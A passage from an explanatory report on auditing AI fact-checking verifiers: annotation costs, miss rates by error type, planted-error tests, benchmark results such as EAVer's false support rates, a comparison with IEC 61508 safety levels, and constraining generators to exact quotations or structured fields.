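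*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed costs for this kind of labelling. Three professional annotators checked each claim, which took a total of nine minutes of work and cost about $7.50. The average answer contained 11.3 claims. At those rates, auditing 6,000 answers would cost about $510,000 and take over 10,000 hours. Using one annotator per claim would cut the cost to about $170,000.

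Saving money this way is risky because labelling mistakes can make a low miss rate look high. Suppose a verifier catches all 300 errors in 6,000 answers and passes every correct one, but the annotators mark 1 percent of the 5,700 correct answers as wrong. Those 57 answers look like misses, so the measured miss rate is 57 of 357, or 16 percent. Someone should therefore re-examine every apparent miss. Annotators can also overlook errors, which hides real misses, so a second person should recheck a sample of the answers marked correct.

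A company that only needs the residual error rate can label fewer answers, because every passed answer counts towards the sample. Finding no errors in 300 passed answers supports a residual rate below about 1 percent. But this doesn't show that the verifier helps, because a good enough generator could achieve the same rate without one.

### Separate rates for stated, reworded and implied errors

A verifier's overall miss rate can hide a type of error that it often misses. When Li and Liu compared their detector for invented financial figures with human labels on 50 samples, it missed 1.1 percent of the overt errors but 46.6 percent of those that required checking a figure's size against the source. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) similarly warns that a good overall AUROC can hide differences between generators or types of question.

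For Drug X, an audit should give separate miss rates for stated errors, such as the wrong number in B and the missing "not" in C, for reworded errors such as D, and for implied errors such as E. Each rate needs its own sample. If one wrong answer in five contains only an implied error, 6,000 audited answers will include about 60 such answers. Even if the verifier missed none of them, the audit would show only that its miss rate for implied errors is probably below 5 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 30,000 answers.

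The annotators also need instructions to look for implied errors, or the audit will miss the same errors as the verifier. They should read the question and the whole answer, write down what a reader would conclude, and compare that with the source.

### What planted errors can test

Planting errors avoids most of the labelling. A tester takes 300 answers known to be correct and changes a number, swaps a name or deletes a "not" in each. All 300 are then wrong, so the tester doesn't need to search through 6,000 answers for errors.

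If a verifier often misses errors planted by deleting a "not", it has a weakness that will probably matter in use. Catching every planted error is much weaker evidence that a verifier is reliable, because the errors generators make by accident are different, as the problems with HaluEval showed. Planted errors also don't show how common each kind of error is, and simple edits rarely produce an answer like E, in which every sentence is true. Pairing claims with their opposites doesn't need labels either, but it gives only a lower bound on how many errors two verifiers both miss.

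Planted errors are most useful between full audits. A developer can run the same set after every update and quickly see whether the verifier has become worse at catching a known kind of error.

### What benchmarks leave unspecified

Niwa and colleagues argue that a fact-checking score depends on where the claims come from, the conditions under which people judge them, and the sources that count as evidence. None of the 14 earlier benchmarks they examined specified all three, and none recorded a date for which its labels were meant to hold. In their own benchmark, the answers to 46 percent of the questions could change over time.

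The team started with 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Each question got two answers from a pool of eleven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a small Llama model split the answers into 1,913 usable claims. For each claim, a search collected up to ten pages from a list of 1,397 approved web domains, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. The team excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might have revealed the verdict.

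The annotators labelled each claim supported, refuted or unsettled as of a given date, with a separate label for claims that nobody could check. They also recorded how directly each claim answered the question. For "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", a claim that the call costs money is a main claim, while one about hospital fees is supplementary. When two other people relabelled 50 claims using the same evidence, all the factuality labels agreed for 94 percent of them.

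Six models then checked the claims, with three main results:

- **Important claims were harder.** All six were less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the gap was statistically clear for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6 percent, but scored only 67.0 percent on main claims.
- **Finding the evidence mattered.** Given only the claim and the passage that settled it, the models had macro-F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.77. When they had to find that passage among several pages, the scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71.
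- **Context could make a checker too lenient.** Adding the question and full answer lowered the scores of all four small open models. One of them, LLM-jp-4, went from labelling 54 percent of claims as supported to 93 percent, even though its instructions were to judge only the claim.

The last result is a problem for catching implied errors, since a verifier needs the whole answer to recognize them. The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, were affected much less. The benchmark is also a limited guide to other uses, because its questions all come from misinformation and its answers from older models. The published scores don't include miss rates.

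### How often checkers accept unsupported claims

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, do report a miss rate for individual claims, which they call the false support rate:

false support rate = unsupported claims marked as supported / all unsupported claims

EAVer is a small language model trained to check long answers by searching the web. It splits an answer into claims and groups those about the same person or subject. If it is confident about every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short note on the evidence and uses that note for the whole group. It makes about three searches per answer, compared with about 16 for the system with the next fewest.

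The table gives false support rates on two test sets. One is FaStFact-Bench, in which people labelled the claims. The other comes from the developers of VeriFastScore, an earlier checker.

| System | Evidence | VeriFastScore test set | FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Memory only | 74% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Memory only | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Memory only | 69% | 42% |
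| SAFE | Search | 64% | 66% |
| FActScore | Search | 57% | 47% |
| VeriScore | Search | 55% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | Search | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | Search | 42% | 36% |

Even the best systems accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Further training reduced this rate for another version of EAVer from 38.5 to 34.2 percent on the VeriFastScore test set. These rates don't apply directly to a grounding verifier, which checks claims against a supplied leaflet rather than the open web. The large models also had no search tool, and the comparison doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

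The miss rates may still understate how often the systems as a whole miss unsupported claims. The test only scores claims that a system has extracted and that resemble a labelled claim, so an unsupported claim that the system never extracts doesn't count as a miss. The results also don't include false alarm rates, so it is hard to tell how much each system gains just by rejecting more claims.

### A comparison with functional safety

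Engineers have long set numerical targets for systems such as emergency shutdowns, which must work when something goes wrong. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives these bands for functions needed less than once a year on average:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Reduction in dangerous events |
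|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A verifier that misses 30 percent of wrong answers reduces the number that reach readers by a factor of 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3, which is well short of the lowest level. Amazon's automated reasoning check missed 2.5 percent of wrong answers in its 2025 test, which would put it within the lowest level, but it flagged 84 percent of correct answers, and the chance of failure on demand doesn't include these false alarms.

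The comparison is also weak because a verifier may face hundreds of wrong answers a day, and for functions needed that often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. Its least strict level requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. A verifier that misses 30 percent of 500 wrong answers a day lets through about six an hour, though many of those errors would be harmless.

Verifier misses also differ from random equipment failures, because a verifier that misses answer E will probably miss it every time, while a worn valve that fails once may work again after a repair. Lundteigen explains that reliability calculations can't always include such systematic faults, which is one reason the standard requires more than meeting a numerical band. It also regulates design, software development and testing.

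The current edition, from 2010, doesn't permit AI in safety functions. One reason, according to Lundteigen, is that training data specify an AI system's behaviour only implicitly. Another is that engineers can't review the system like ordinary code. The next edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. A draft published by BSI, the British standards body, would cover one class of AI software directly and another only with additional requirements.

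Verifier developers could still monitor their verifiers after deployment, as plant operators monitor safety systems. Operators record failures, recalculate the failure rate and test more often if it is too high. A company could likewise keep labelling a random sample of the answers its verifier passes, and repeat the full audit whenever it changes the generator or the documents.

### Matching the role to the evidence

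Whether a verifier is good enough depends on its job. If it certifies a narrow class of claims, such as numbers that match a labelled field, the audit has to show that few certified claims are wrong. False alarms matter less, because uncertified claims can go to another check. The strict number checker described earlier certified 85 numbers, seven of them wrongly, so its true error rate could be as high as 16 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, a developer would have to check about 300 certified numbers and find no errors.

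A verifier that decides which answers people review first has to rank wrong answers near the top. In the cardiology study, the 11 claims that the second model disputed were less than 4 percent of the accepted sample but contained about a third of its estimated errors. Reviewing them first would be a good use of a doctor's time, though that estimate also depends on very few errors. A model's own confidence may be a worse guide. EAVer's final verdicts were right for 80 percent of the claims it had marked as low confidence, but for 67 percent of those it had marked as medium.

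Blocking or rewriting answers without review requires a low false alarm rate as well, because nobody will correct a mistaken flag. The cardiology pipeline rewrote flagged claims automatically, and this rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in its final answers. If the company also sends out answers that pass the verifier without anyone reading them, the rate of errors left in them must be acceptable for each kind of error, including implied ones.

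### Making answers easier to check

Developers can also make verification easier by restricting what the generator writes. If it may only quote the source, a program can check that each quotation matches exactly. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had people evaluate seven systems on 480 questions. People took over 40 percent longer to check paraphrased sentences than quoted ones, and up to three times as long to check freely written ones. But they also found free writing more useful, rating it up to 200 percent higher than plain extracts.

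One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer listed facts about both films and their directors but left the reader to work out the conclusion. A more freely worded answer began with "No" and gave each director's nationality. For questions like this, a ban on rewording removes much of the benefit of using a language model.

Asking a model to quote isn't enough to get exact quotations. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that, in the worst case, only 37 percent of a model's supposed quotations appeared word for word in the source. Their alternative uses a program that, once the model opens a quotation, allows only a closing bracket or words that continue an exact passage from the source. This raised the share of exact quotations to between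 98 and 100 percent. Fluency scores changed little, but the average time per answer roughly doubled, to about three seconds.

Exact quotations can still mislead, as answer E does. A structured answer could prevent this error by requiring certain fields:

- Reduction in migraine days: 2 a month
- Length of trial: 12 weeks
- Tested in pregnant women: no

If the company stores the source's facts in the same form, a program can compare the fields directly. It would catch answer B's error because 12 would be in the wrong field. The generator also could not leave out that Drug X has not been tested in pregnancy. But the form covers only what its designer anticipated, so it would not answer someone who asks whether Drug X works better than their current medicine.
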